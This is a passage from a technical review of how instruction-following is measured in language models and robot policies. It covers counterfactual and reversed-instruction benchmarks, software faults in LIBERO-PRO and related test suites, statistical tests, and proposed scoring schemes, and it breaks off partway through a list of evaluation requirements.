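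A more direct test, like the instruction swap used with robots, gives a model the same question with two different instructions. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) applies this test to five Qwen3.5 models. The ordinary instruction was to choose the correct option, name the sentiment of a text or give the answer to a sum. The unusual one was to choose an incorrect option, name the opposite sentiment or give twice the answer.

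They measured how often a model gave the usual answer anyway, counting only questions that it could answer:

failure rate = questions with the correct answer under both instructions / questions with the correct answer under the ordinary instruction

The table gives the failure rates on four of their nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | School science | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
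|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models could answer most of the reading and science questions, but they usually gave the correct option even when told to avoid it. The largest almost always avoided it. Arithmetic was an exception, as the largest model left the answer undoubled more often than the second-largest did. The smallest model's arithmetic figure is unreliable because the model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems to begin with.

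Wording mattered most for the medium-sized models. On film reviews, the failure rate of the 9-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three wordings. An average near 50% therefore doesn't mean the model followed half the requests under each wording.

Counting only questions that the model can answer avoids treating its ordinary mistakes as failures to follow the instruction. On a set of social media comments, the largest model gave the true sentiment 10.0% of the time when asked for the opposite, but its failure rate, which counts only comments it can classify correctly, was 2.7%. The model misjudges about a tenth of these comments, and when it follows the instruction and reverses a wrong judgement, it gives the true sentiment.

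The researchers tested one family of models and did not let them reason before answering. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, they recorded which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Another approach is to keep a familiar task but change one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks. The models had to add in base 9, for example, or use a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In base 9, 27 + 14 is 42, so a model that answers 41 has added in base 10. The control was the same task with its usual rule.

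GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 nearly always did worse with the changed rule, although usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from almost perfect to almost zero. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

A model might fail because it missed the new rule, so the researchers also asked a simpler question that depends on the rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. In a drawing task, GPT-4 had to write code for an upside-down picture with a line along the top. It flipped the line correctly but left a house and a penguin upright.

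Passing the check shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that it tried to in the main task. It might have added in base 10 out of habit, or tried base 9 and made a carrying mistake. Counting the wrong answers that would be right in base 10 would help distinguish these two explanations.

Base 9 may also be slightly harder than base 10 for any solver. But the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so familiarity probably explains part of the gap. All four models date from early 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

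### Requests that go against training conventions

People who write example answers for training tend to follow the same conventions, such as adding comments to code and putting advice in a list. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions that go against such conventions, half in English and half in Chinese. One asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Another sets ten easy questions and tells the model to get exactly five right.

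OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English questions, with 75.7%. GPT-5 scored 73.7% and Claude 4 Opus 67.2%. The benchmark's only control is a comparison with IFEval, an older test of more conventional instructions. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, for example, ranked fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on the new benchmark. Because the benchmark has no matched ordinary version of each request, the scores do not show how much of the difficulty comes from habit. Getting exactly five questions right also requires keeping count, and some models may avoid false answers because their training rewarded true ones.

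Models that reason at length before answering generally scored higher, but the effect depended on the request. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-235B on the English questions.

| Type of request | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 40.3% | 54.2% |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9% | 58.4% |
| Code without comments | 85.4% | 79.7% |
| Questions with a hidden error | 34.8% | 5.9% |

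In one question with a hidden error, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to work out how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so the right response is to point out that none of them is correct. A model that picks a letter anyway is following the format, much as a robot given a contradictory instruction carries on with the usual task. Reasoning made the model much better at giving wrong answers on request, but much worse at rejecting a faulty question.

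More recently, *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 60 tasks with many rules each. On average, the models' accuracy was 5.81 percentage points lower on rules that oppose their observed defaults than it was overall. Every model had such a gap, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.6% on these rules and 85.9% overall. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder for other reasons, so habit may not explain the whole gap.

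A test in which two instructions conflict shows which one the model gives priority, not whether its behaviour depends on instructions. Suppose a developer's system prompt, which sets standing rules for the model, requires answers in English, and a user asks for French. The model follows an instruction whichever of the two languages it uses. To measure how much the model's behaviour depends on the user's request, an experimenter would keep the system prompt fixed and change only the request, within what the system prompt allows. If the request broke the system prompt's rules, a model that correctly gave priority to the developer would look as if it were ignoring the user.

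### Reasoning models that override stated conditions

Extended reasoning can also lead a model to solve a familiar problem instead of the one it was given, even after its reasoning has identified the difference. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble well-known ones. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and gave the growing population from the Fibonacci puzzle.

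The researchers compared models with and without extended reasoning. They used another language model to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the stated conditions. The table shows the puzzle results.

| Model | Correct, without extended reasoning | Correct, with extended reasoning | Conditions understood, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 96.3% |
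| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 97.7% |

Reasoning greatly reduced success for three of these pairs, made little difference for two and helped for the last. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved only 38.3% of the puzzles whose conditions it had understood, so it must have gone wrong at a later step in most of these. It probably had the skill to solve them, because the alterations make these puzzles trivial.

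The mathematics results have a more direct control. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 72.8% of the original problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 29.6% of the altered ones. But these results are harder to interpret, because the altered problems may be more difficult and the model may have memorised some of the originals.

The researchers traced where the reasoning went wrong by checking whether each paragraph of a response was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. In responses with wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its success on the altered AIME problems to 51.5%, but lowered it to 28.7% on the originals. The model needs long reasoning to solve the original problems, but on an altered problem, long reasoning gives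 it more opportunity to go back to solving the original.

### Altered riddles and newer models

The newest models in that study date from early 2025. The riddle experiment tested nine models, several from 2026. Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Each model answered every version ten times, with a one-sentence explanation. To check for memorisation, they also gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word.

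| | Correct, original riddle | Correct, altered riddle | Originals reproduced almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

All nine models did significantly worse on the altered riddles, while people did better on them. In 90.8% of the models' errors on these riddles, the model looked for a trick where a literal answer was enough. A scene habit would produce this pattern.

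Memorisation seems to contribute to the errors on altered riddles. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and solved most of the altered ones, so a model can memorise a riddle and still solve the altered version.

None of the models used extended reasoning in this experiment. Extended reasoning could help them notice the altered word, or it could lead them back to the familiar riddle, as it did with the 2025 puzzles.

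Language models show a similar habit when they answer practical questions. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions where an unstated physical constraint rules out the usual answer. For example, walking to a nearby place is normally sensible, but someone going to a car wash to have their car washed needs to take the car.

### Three explanations for a failure

When a model gives the usual answer to an unusual request, it may not have used the instruction. Or it may have used the instruction but been unable to do the unusual task. It may also have treated the request as a mistake and answered the question the user seemed to mean. That can be helpful, since a person who misquotes a riddle may well want the answer to the original.

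The table shows how three checks could separate these explanations.

| Check | Did not use the instruction | Could not do the task | Assumed a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at which wrong answer the model gives | The usual answer | Often some other wrong answer | The usual answer |
| Make the same request in unfamiliar wording | Usually succeeds | Fails | Usually succeeds |
| Say that the wording is deliberate | Still fails | Still fails | Succeeds |

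Farajidizaji and Raina's doubling task allows the first check. A model that tries to double 12 and gets 26 has made an arithmetic error, while one that answers 12 has done the usual task. Their multiple-choice task is less informative, because any incorrect option counts as following the instruction, even if the model chose it out of confusion. In both tasks, the model is unlikely to have assumed that the instruction was a mistake, since a request to "intentionally select an incorrect option" is hard to read as a typing error.

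Jang, Kim and colleagues found direct signs of the third explanation in the models' written reasoning. Some responses attributed an odd condition to a typing or translation error. One model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs.

They therefore added a statement that the problem contained no errors and that the model had to follow it as written. Depending on the wording, this raised Qwen3-32B's success on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. The margins of error are about six to eight points, so the size of this gain is uncertain. Treating the alterations as mistakes may explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them, unless the model also treated the added statement as false.

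The riddle experiment makes a lack of skill an unlikely explanation, because most people found the simple answers to the altered riddles. It does not show whether a model answered from a habit triggered by the familiar scene or assumed the changes were mistakes, since the prompt never said they were deliberate. An experimenter could say so in the prompt, and could also ask the cowboy question about a courier who arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Monday. If a model answers the courier question literally but still treats Friday as a horse in the cowboy question, even after reading that the wording is deliberate, it is responding to the familiar riddle.

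## When the test itself is faulty

An instruction test works only if the robot receives the intended instruction in a scene where the robot can carry it out. Software bugs can violate either condition without producing an error message, and the resulting scores then look like findings about the robot.

### LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks

LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark behind the salad dressing example, alters LIBERO's tasks by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with success rates above 90% on ordinary LIBERO fell to 0% under some of these changes. When the task changed, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% in all four suites, and π0.5 scored at most 1%.

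A software fault alone could have produced the scores on the changed tasks. Each LIBERO task has a file containing its instruction and its success condition. To create a changed task, LIBERO-PRO writes a new instruction and condition into the file but keeps the old instruction in the file's name. The released evaluation code takes the instruction from the name, so the agent receives the old one.

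Suppose the original task is to put the bowl on the cabinet and the new one is to put the plate there. The robot is still told to move the bowl, but the grader checks for the plate. A robot that follows its instruction puts the bowl on the cabinet and fails, as does one that ignores its instruction and does the scene's usual task, so the score cannot distinguish them.

Anyone can see the mismatch by comparing the code with the task files, and both *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* and *RageVLA* (2026) describe it. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged it in the project's public repository and recommend reading the instruction from inside the file. The table shows how this correction affects π0.5's success on changed tasks. The corrected figures come from a re-evaluation posted in an issue thread. The last column gives results for the small policy that *RageVLA* introduces,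 which also received the correct instructions.

| Suite | π0.5, published leaderboard | π0.5, correct instruction | *RageVLA*'s policy, correct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0% | 22% | 20% |
| Spatial | 1% | 53% | 51% |
| Long | 1% | 18% | 42% |
| Object | 1% | 10% | 96% |
| Average | 1% | 26% | 52% |

An issue thread is a weak source, but *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports its own runs with the correction, and their scores are within about a point of the thread's on every suite. The correction overturns the original conclusion on Spatial, where π0.5 completes more than half of the changed tasks. It makes much less difference on Object, where π0.5's score rises only to 11.0% in the paper's runs.

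A scripted oracle completed 90 of 100 of these trials, so it is unlikely that the low score came from impossible tasks or from the wrong instruction still reaching the robot. The oracle is a program that gets the objects' exact positions from the simulator and reads the target's name from the delivered instruction, so with the old fault it would have kept fetching the wrong object. Its score doesn't show how hard the tasks are for a policy that has to find the objects with a camera.

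The fault also distorts comparisons between models. *RageVLA*'s 52% looks far better than the leaderboard's 1%. With the correct instructions, however, its average is twice π0.5's, and it does slightly worse than π0.5 on Goal and Spatial.

### Which published figures the fault affects

The fault can affect only the changed-task and reworded-instruction conditions, because only these alter the instruction. In the reworded condition, the faulty code gives the robot the original sentence, so a high score merely repeats the ordinary result. This made no difference to π0.5's score, which stayed at 96% when the model received the actual rewordings. OpenVLA's published scores of 96–98% are more doubtful, given how much its score dropped in Li, Tan and colleagues' tests with other rewordings.

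*RageVLA* could not determine which source of instructions each leaderboard entry used, so other models' scores in these two conditions are uncertain, though not necessarily wrong.

The remaining conditions keep the original instruction, so the fault does not affect them. OpenVLA and π0 also scored 0% in all four suites when objects swapped places, and π0.5 scored between 8% and 38%. The reported drop from above 90% to 0% therefore still holds for two of the three models when objects are moved.

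The demonstration with random letters was a separate experiment that neither account of the fault covers. Xie and Alanwar's results also support the basic observation, since OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in all their Object trials with unreadable instructions.

LIBERO-PRO has another problem that a scripted oracle could catch. An additional set of tests moves the target by 7 to 35 cm, and some of these trials are impossible. At 35 cm in one direction, the target starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In that direction, *RageVLA*'s policy succeeded in 44.5% of all trials but 83.0% of the possible ones, while π0.5 scored 0% by either count. At 35 cm in the other direction, four tasks have the basket off the table and a fifth task's file does not load.

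### The text that reaches the model

A null test can go wrong in a similar way. LeRobot, an open-source library for running robot policies, has a version of GR00T N1.7 that replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task," so an experimenter who enters an empty string is testing a vague request. Jang and colleagues handled empty strings in their own software, and recommend that researchers report the exact text the model received.

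The replacement probably matters more for some models than for others. The official GR00T completed some task in 43.5% of trials with a truly empty string and 51.5% with "do something", the most similar request in the main results. The difference was much larger for SmolVLA, which went to the stove in one case and usually touched nothing in the other.

Software can also add text to a valid instruction. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found that the released code for LIBERO-Plus appends each test's settings to most of the instructions. A trial meant to test a new camera angle might then give the robot a normal request followed by camera identifiers. If the robot fails, the experimenter blames the camera angle, although the added text may be the cause. *ELMO* (2026) reports the same problem and removes the extra text from trials that are not about language, but keeps the deliberate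 rewordings.

The fault affects some models far more than others:

| Model | Success with the released instructions | Success with corrected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 51.5% | 70.8% |
| La-JEPA, smallest version | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.8% | 84.9% |
| StarVLA | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| NowWAM | 86.2% | 86.2% |

NowWAM ranks first with the released instructions but falls behind all three versions of La-JEPA with the corrected ones. NowWAM may be good at picking out the request from the surrounding text, or it may make little use of the text at all. The fault gives an advantage to both kinds of model.

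### Targets that stay in one place

The starting positions of the objects can also make a test easier than its designers intended. LIBERO's task files declare a region where the target may start, and the benchmark comes with 50 fixed starting arrangements per task. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared the two in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*. In the Object suite, the declared region is 5 × 5 cm, but the target's actual positions span at most 1.9 cm. In six of the ten tasks, the target is at the same point in all 50 arrangements. The other three suites use their full declared regions.

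They summarise this with the placement radius, which is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all of an object's starting positions:

R = min_c max_s ‖x(s) − c‖

Here x(s) is the object's position in arrangement s, and c is the centre of the circle. A robot that always aims at c misses the object by at most R. The average radius for the targets is 0.30 cm in the Object suite, compared with 1.48 cm in Goal, 2.15 cm in Spatial and 3.10 cm in Long.

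To find out whether this could affect a score, the researchers built a controller that receives only the task number, with no image or command. It looks up the average positions of the target and the basket, then makes the same kind of pick-and-place movement every time. This is close to a pure lookup policy, with the task number in place of the instruction. On the alphabet soup task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials.

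They then drew new positions for the soup from the whole declared region and left everything else unchanged. The controller's success rate fell to 10 of 30 trials. When they gave the same controller the soup's true position at the start of each trial, it succeeded in all 30, so the drop was not due to the new positions being harder to reach.

This experiment covers one task and one controller, and Allada and colleagues do not show that any trained policy exploits the defect. They also tested a version that had learned to predict the target's position. Its successes fell from 19 to 13 out of 30, but chance or unfamiliar positions could explain the drop.

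For π0.5, the defect probably makes little difference to the ordinary score. *RageVLA* found that π0.5 still succeeded in 91–92% of Object trials when the target moved 7 cm, compared with 100% when it stayed put. Every point in the declared region is within about 3.5 cm of the centre, and π0.5 can adjust to shifts of that size.

### Differences caused by chance

Even when the text and the scene are correct, a robot may behave differently under two instructions by chance. Many policies generate movements from random numbers, which are determined by a seed. As the null tests of GR00T showed, a different seed often leads to a different outcome from the same start. If a robot fetches the salad dressing when asked and does something else when the instruction is empty, one trial of each cannot show that the instruction caused the difference.

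Matched starts remove some of this variation, because without them one instruction might get the easier starts by chance. Jang and colleagues also matched the seeds and ran both trials of each pair on the same graphics processor.

Matching does not show whether the result would hold with other random numbers, so they also repeated their main GR00T tests with three more seeds. The rate at which their fine-tuned checkpoint completed some task without an instruction varied by 10.5 percentage points between seeds. A ten-point gap between two models, each tested with one seed, may therefore be very weak evidence that the models differ.

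The variation also matters when researchers compare movements instead of outcomes. The noise floor is how much an agent's actions vary when only the seed changes. To measure it, Jang and colleagues gave each policy the same instruction ten times from each of 50 starts and calculated the distances between the first movements it planned. They set a threshold that 95% of these distances fell below, which was 1.18 for the fine-tuned GR00T. The planned movement typically changed by 0.23 when "do something" replaced an empty instruction, and by 2.67 when a real instruction did.

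A change below the noise floor does not prove that a policy ignores its instruction. For π0.5, 22% of real instructions changed the first movement by less than this threshold. These cases were concentrated in three tasks, including the policy's default task, putting the bowl on the plate. A policy that already heads for the bowl would probably move much the same way when instructed to do that task.

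### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares two conditions tested from the same starting arrangements. Suppose a robot begins from each of 40 arrangements twice, once with a request for the salad dressing and once with an empty instruction. The table shows how many arrangements led to each combination of outcomes in the two trials.

| | Fetched it without an instruction | Did not fetch it without an instruction |
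|---|---|---|
| Fetched it when asked | 24 | 9 |
| Did not fetch it when asked | 1 | 6 |

The robot fetched the salad dressing 33 times when asked and 25 times without an instruction. In 30 arrangements the result was the same both times, so these do not separate the two conditions. The test uses the other ten. In nine of them the robot fetched the dressing only when asked, and in one it did so only without an instruction. If the instruction made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would then be 22/1,024, or about 2%.

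The same totals could have provided much weaker evidence. If the robot had scored 33 and 25 with 14 arrangements favouring the request and six favouring the empty instruction, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. In the alphabet soup experiment, the lookup controller succeeded only before the repair in 17 pairs and only after it in two, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

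A small sample can hide a large effect. When Allada and colleagues made their controller aim 2 cm away from the target on another task, its success fell from 10 of 10 to 5 of 10. After they corrected for testing several distances, the p-value was 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Finding no significant difference between a real and an empty instruction in ten trials is therefore poor evidence that a robot ignores language.

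McNemar's test also assumes that every start is independent, but trials of the same task tend to turn out alike, and Jang and colleagues' 200 starts come from only ten tasks. To account for this, they repeatedly drew a random selection of tasks, then starts within those tasks, and recalculated each rate. With an empty instruction, Fast-WAM completed some task in 30.5% of trials, with a range of 21.5–40.5%. Treating all 200 trials as independent would give a range of roughly 24–37%. They caution that even the wider range may be too narrow with so few tasks, and running more trials of the same ten would not fix that.

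## What a trustworthy measure would require

A trustworthy measure of instruction dependence gives a high score only to an agent that does what the instruction asks because of the instruction. Evaluators use five main kinds of measure, and each can give a misleading score.

| Measure | What it estimates | Agent with a misleading score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in success without the instruction | How much the agent needs familiar text to do the designated task | Freezes without text, but ignores what the text says |
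| Grounding rate | How often the agent reaches the requested object | Touches every object in view |
| Faithful against biased completion | Whether the request or the designated task prevails | Obeys but drops things, or looks up memorised movements |
| Distance between actions under two instructions | How much the words change the movement | Moves differently for each wording, at random |
| Mutual information between instruction and action | How well an observer could infer the instruction from the action | Consistently does the wrong task |

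### How the measures go wrong

The drop in success can make equally disobedient policies look very different. Jiang and colleagues tested LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM, two policies that learn to predict video as well as movements, on LIBERO's Object suite. When the instruction named another object in view, LingBot-VA still went for the object from the original instruction in 96.3% of trials, and Fast-WAM did so in 98.3%. But when an unrelated sentence replaced the instruction, LingBot-VA's success fell from 99.6% to 49.2%, and Fast-WAM's only from 100% to 87.0%, which would suggest that LingBot-VA depends far more on language.

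The opposite error is also possible. If an obedient agent's default happens to be the designated task, removing the instruction costs it nothing.

An agent that drags its gripper along a whole row of objects has a grounding rate of 100%. Recording only the first object it touches solves this problem. Neither version of the measure detects a lookup policy while the objects stay in their usual places.

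Fang and colleagues report faithful and biased scores together, which shows whether an agent that failed a request did the task the scene was designed for instead. An agent that tries to follow instructions but carries them out badly scores low on both. An agent that ignores language also scores low on both if it defaults to some other task, such as putting the bowl on the plate in a scene designed for turning on the stove. A low biased score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows instructions.

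Mutual information does not depend on whether the agent does the right thing. Suppose an agent fetches the ketchup when told to fetch the salad dressing, the milk when told to fetch the ketchup, and the salad dressing when told to fetch the milk. An observer who knows this can always infer the instruction from the item fetched. If the three requests are equally frequent, the mutual information is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the same as for a perfectly obedient agent. Estimates from few trials also tend to be above zero even when the instruction has no effect.

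The same quantity is more useful in training. Glossop and colleagues derive a lower bound on it from the simple commands, c, that they use to label movements:

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

If the movement determines the simple command, the movement must share at least as much information with the full instruction as the command does. Adding demonstrations of different commands for the same image can raise this minimum. In training, the demonstrations also determine which movement is right for each instruction, but a test that measures only shared information doesn't check whether the agent made the right movement.

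### Scoring an instruction-by-task table

A better measure compares every instruction with every task the agent could do. The following example uses invented numbers. Salad dressing, ketchup and milk stand on a counter, and a robot can put any of them in a basket. The designated task is to put the salad dressing in the basket. An evaluator gives each instruction many times from the same starting conditions and records the share of trials in which the robot completes each task. The robot in this example has a habit triggered by the scene, but it sometimes follows the instruction.

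| Instruction | Fetches the salad dressing | Fetches the ketchup | Fetches the milk | Completes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad dressing | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Ketchup | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Milk | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Empty | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The effect of the instruction is the average, over the tasks j, of:

P(does j | told j) − P(does j | told another task)

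The difference is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for the salad dressing and 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38 for both the ketchup and the milk, so the average effect is about 0.39. A perfectly obedient and skilful robot scores 1. A robot that picks the three items at rates of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 under every instruction scores 0, although it succeeds 90% of the time on its habitual task.

If every instruction is equally frequent, the formula amounts to a marking scheme. With n tasks, a trial earns one point if the robot completes the requested task, loses 1/(n − 1) of a point if it completes a different one, and earns nothing if it completes none. With three tasks, a trial loses half a point for a wrong one. Guessing averages out to zero, as in a multiple-choice exam that deducts marks for wrong answers. With 20 independent trials of each instruction, the robot that ignores language would score between about −0.09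 and 0.09 in 95% of cases.

The row for the empty instruction is not used in the score, but it shows which task the agent does by default. Asking for the salad dressing raises the chance of getting it by only 0.10, while asking for the ketchup raises the chance of getting ketchup by 0.35. An evaluator who tested only the designated task, the salad dressing, would conclude that the instruction hardly matters.

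The next table gives scores for five other invented agents. The "first touch" column applies the same formula to the first object the gripper touches. For the last column, each of the three objects moves to a position another one held.

| Agent | Success on the designated task | Drop without the instruction | Effect on completion | Effect on first touch | Effect on completion after objects trade places |
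|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores language | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ignores language but freezes without text | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Obeys but is clumsy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Varies with wording at random | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Looks up memorised movements | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.45 |

The clumsy agent finishes only 40% of its tasks, but it nearly always touches the right object first. The lookup policy looks excellent until the objects move. Then it fetches a wrong object 90% of the time and loses half a point for each one.

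The scores for the agent that varies at random apply when the evaluator tries many wordings. With only one sentence per task, each sentence has a one in three chance of triggering the right movement, so one in 27 such agents would appear to obey all three.

Published results rarely fill the whole table, and a partly filled one can mislead. In the Object trials that Jiang and colleagues ran, π0.5 did the original task 29 percentage points more often when told to than when told to fetch something else. But it completed the new task in only 11.5% of trials, so the instruction's effect on that task is at most 11.5 points. In many of the other trials, the new instruction disrupted the original task without producing the new one. The language share that Li, Tan and colleagues calculated has the same weakness, because it counts only how often a model stops doing the original task.

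Jang and colleagues recorded enough data in the Goal kitchen to calculate the effect for instruction swaps. Their two GR00T checkpoints score about 0.92 and 0.96.

### Action distance as an on-off switch

Comparing planned movements takes less work than watching whole trials, because the policy only has to produce its first few actions. Jang and colleagues used this comparison to build what they call a gate. Before the robot moves, the policy plans one movement for the given instruction and one for an empty instruction, using the same image and random numbers. If the distance between the plans exceeds the 95th percentile of noise-floor distances, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it holds still for the whole trial.

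The table shows how often the gate kept the robot still with "do something" and "xxx", and how it affected success with real instructions.

| Checkpoint | Held still with "do something" or "xxx" | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 98.5–99.5% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, official version | at least 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
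| Fast-WAM | at least 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 100% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| π0.5 | 66.0–89.5% | 96.0% | 73.5% |

The gate worked for five of the six checkpoints, where it wrongly stopped no more than 5% of real instructions. For π0.5, it stopped 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the trials with "xxx". An empty instruction produces two identical plans, so the gate always stops it, whatever the policy has learned.

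The empty string may be a poor reference point for π0.5, which responds to it much as it does to a request for its default task. Only 5.7% of pairs of real instructions produced first movements within the threshold, so π0.5 distinguishes real instructions from one another better than the gate suggests. Another possible explanation, which Jang and colleagues propose but have not tested, is that the gate detects whether the text changes the first movement, not whether it is a valid instruction.

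The result also depends on when the evaluator measures the distance. For the fine-tuned GR00T, 11.1% of pairs of real instructions were within the threshold at the start of a trial. By step 75, when the gripper had usually touched an object, 94.6% were. *DeRail* (2026), which studies instructions that change while a robot is working, shows that the movements planned for the same four instructions nearly overlap at one moment and clearly differ at another. A small distance in the middle of a grasp is therefore poor evidence that a policy ignores language.

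### Large distances without a change of target

A large distance can also be misleading. For example, in *EndoVLA-OOV*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to steer the tip of an endoscope towards suspicious spots in a model stomach. They took 2,012 moments from recorded demonstrations, changed only the instruction, and measured how far the planned motor commands moved from the original plan. Each distance combines 40 commands, two for each of 20 steps.

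| Original task | Another trained instruction | Empty instruction | Shuffled words | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the white oval | 17.9–33.4 | 19.2 | 13.2 | 43.0 |
| Track the nodule | 32.9–48.1 | 37.9 | 29.3 | 59.2 |
| Track the orange lesion | 29.8–50.1 | 44.4 | 29.4 | 61.2 |
| Search for the white oval | 19.7–34.6 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 33.1 |
| Search for the nodule | 28.8–48.6 | 43.4 | 35.9 | 58.1 |
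| Search for the orange lesion | 28.9–54.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 54.4 |

The new sentence was "Please look for the small bump near the antrum" (the antrum is the lower part of the stomach). In the search for the nodule, this names the same target as the original instruction, so the plan should hardly change. But the plan changed by 58.1, more than under any of the five wrong instructions from training. An evaluator who relied on distance would record the strongest response to language in the only case where the request had stayed the same.

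Ng and colleagues used the same random numbers throughout, so the differences come from the instructions. But without a noise floor, readers cannot tell whether a distance of 13.2 is large.

The physical trials are better evidence about whether the robot follows instructions. With two targets in the same model stomach, and using a version of the policy trained on more data, the robot found the requested target in 7 of 10 trials for each of the two requests. In an animal organ, it found the nodule in 10 of 10 trials with new wording and 9 of 10 with the standard wording. These instructions differed from the one in the table, so the results do not show how the robot would respond to that one.

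Measuring how far an agent's movements change with the instruction is more useful when the test also checks whether they go in the right direction. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy on short commands such as "move upward to approach the target", for which the right direction is known. They counted how often the planned movement went the right way. They also divided the average distance between movements for different directions by the average distance between movements for the same direction. A ratio near 1 means that changing the instruction makes no more difference than repeating it.

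When the image matched the command, the policy moved in the right direction in 98% of 100 cases, and the ratio was 2.35. When the image came from a movement in the opposite direction, those figures fell to 35% and 1.03, so the image influenced the policy more than the words did. This method suits commands whose direction is the same in every scene. The right direction for "fetch the ketchup" depends on where the ketchup is, so the evaluator has to score the object instead of the direction.

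A small change in a robot's movement when its instruction changes is also ambiguous. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react little to rewording, which is desirable because the task is the same. They also react little to requests for missing objects, even though the robot should then stop or raise an objection.

### Eight requirements

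The agents and faults above lead to eight requirements:

- The evaluator logs the exact text the model receives, because software can alter it without an error message.
- Every instruction runs from the same starts, with the same seeds and time limit, so that only the instruction can explain a difference.
- Each requested task is feasible and within the agent's skill, so that a failure reflects the agent's choice.
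- The evaluator records what the agent did instead, because an ordinary score treats ignoring a request and fumbling it as the same failure.
- Scenes that give the task away get a separate score, because an average can hide complete failure in them.
- Each request comes in several wordings, so that a lucky match between one sentence and one movement does not count as obedience.
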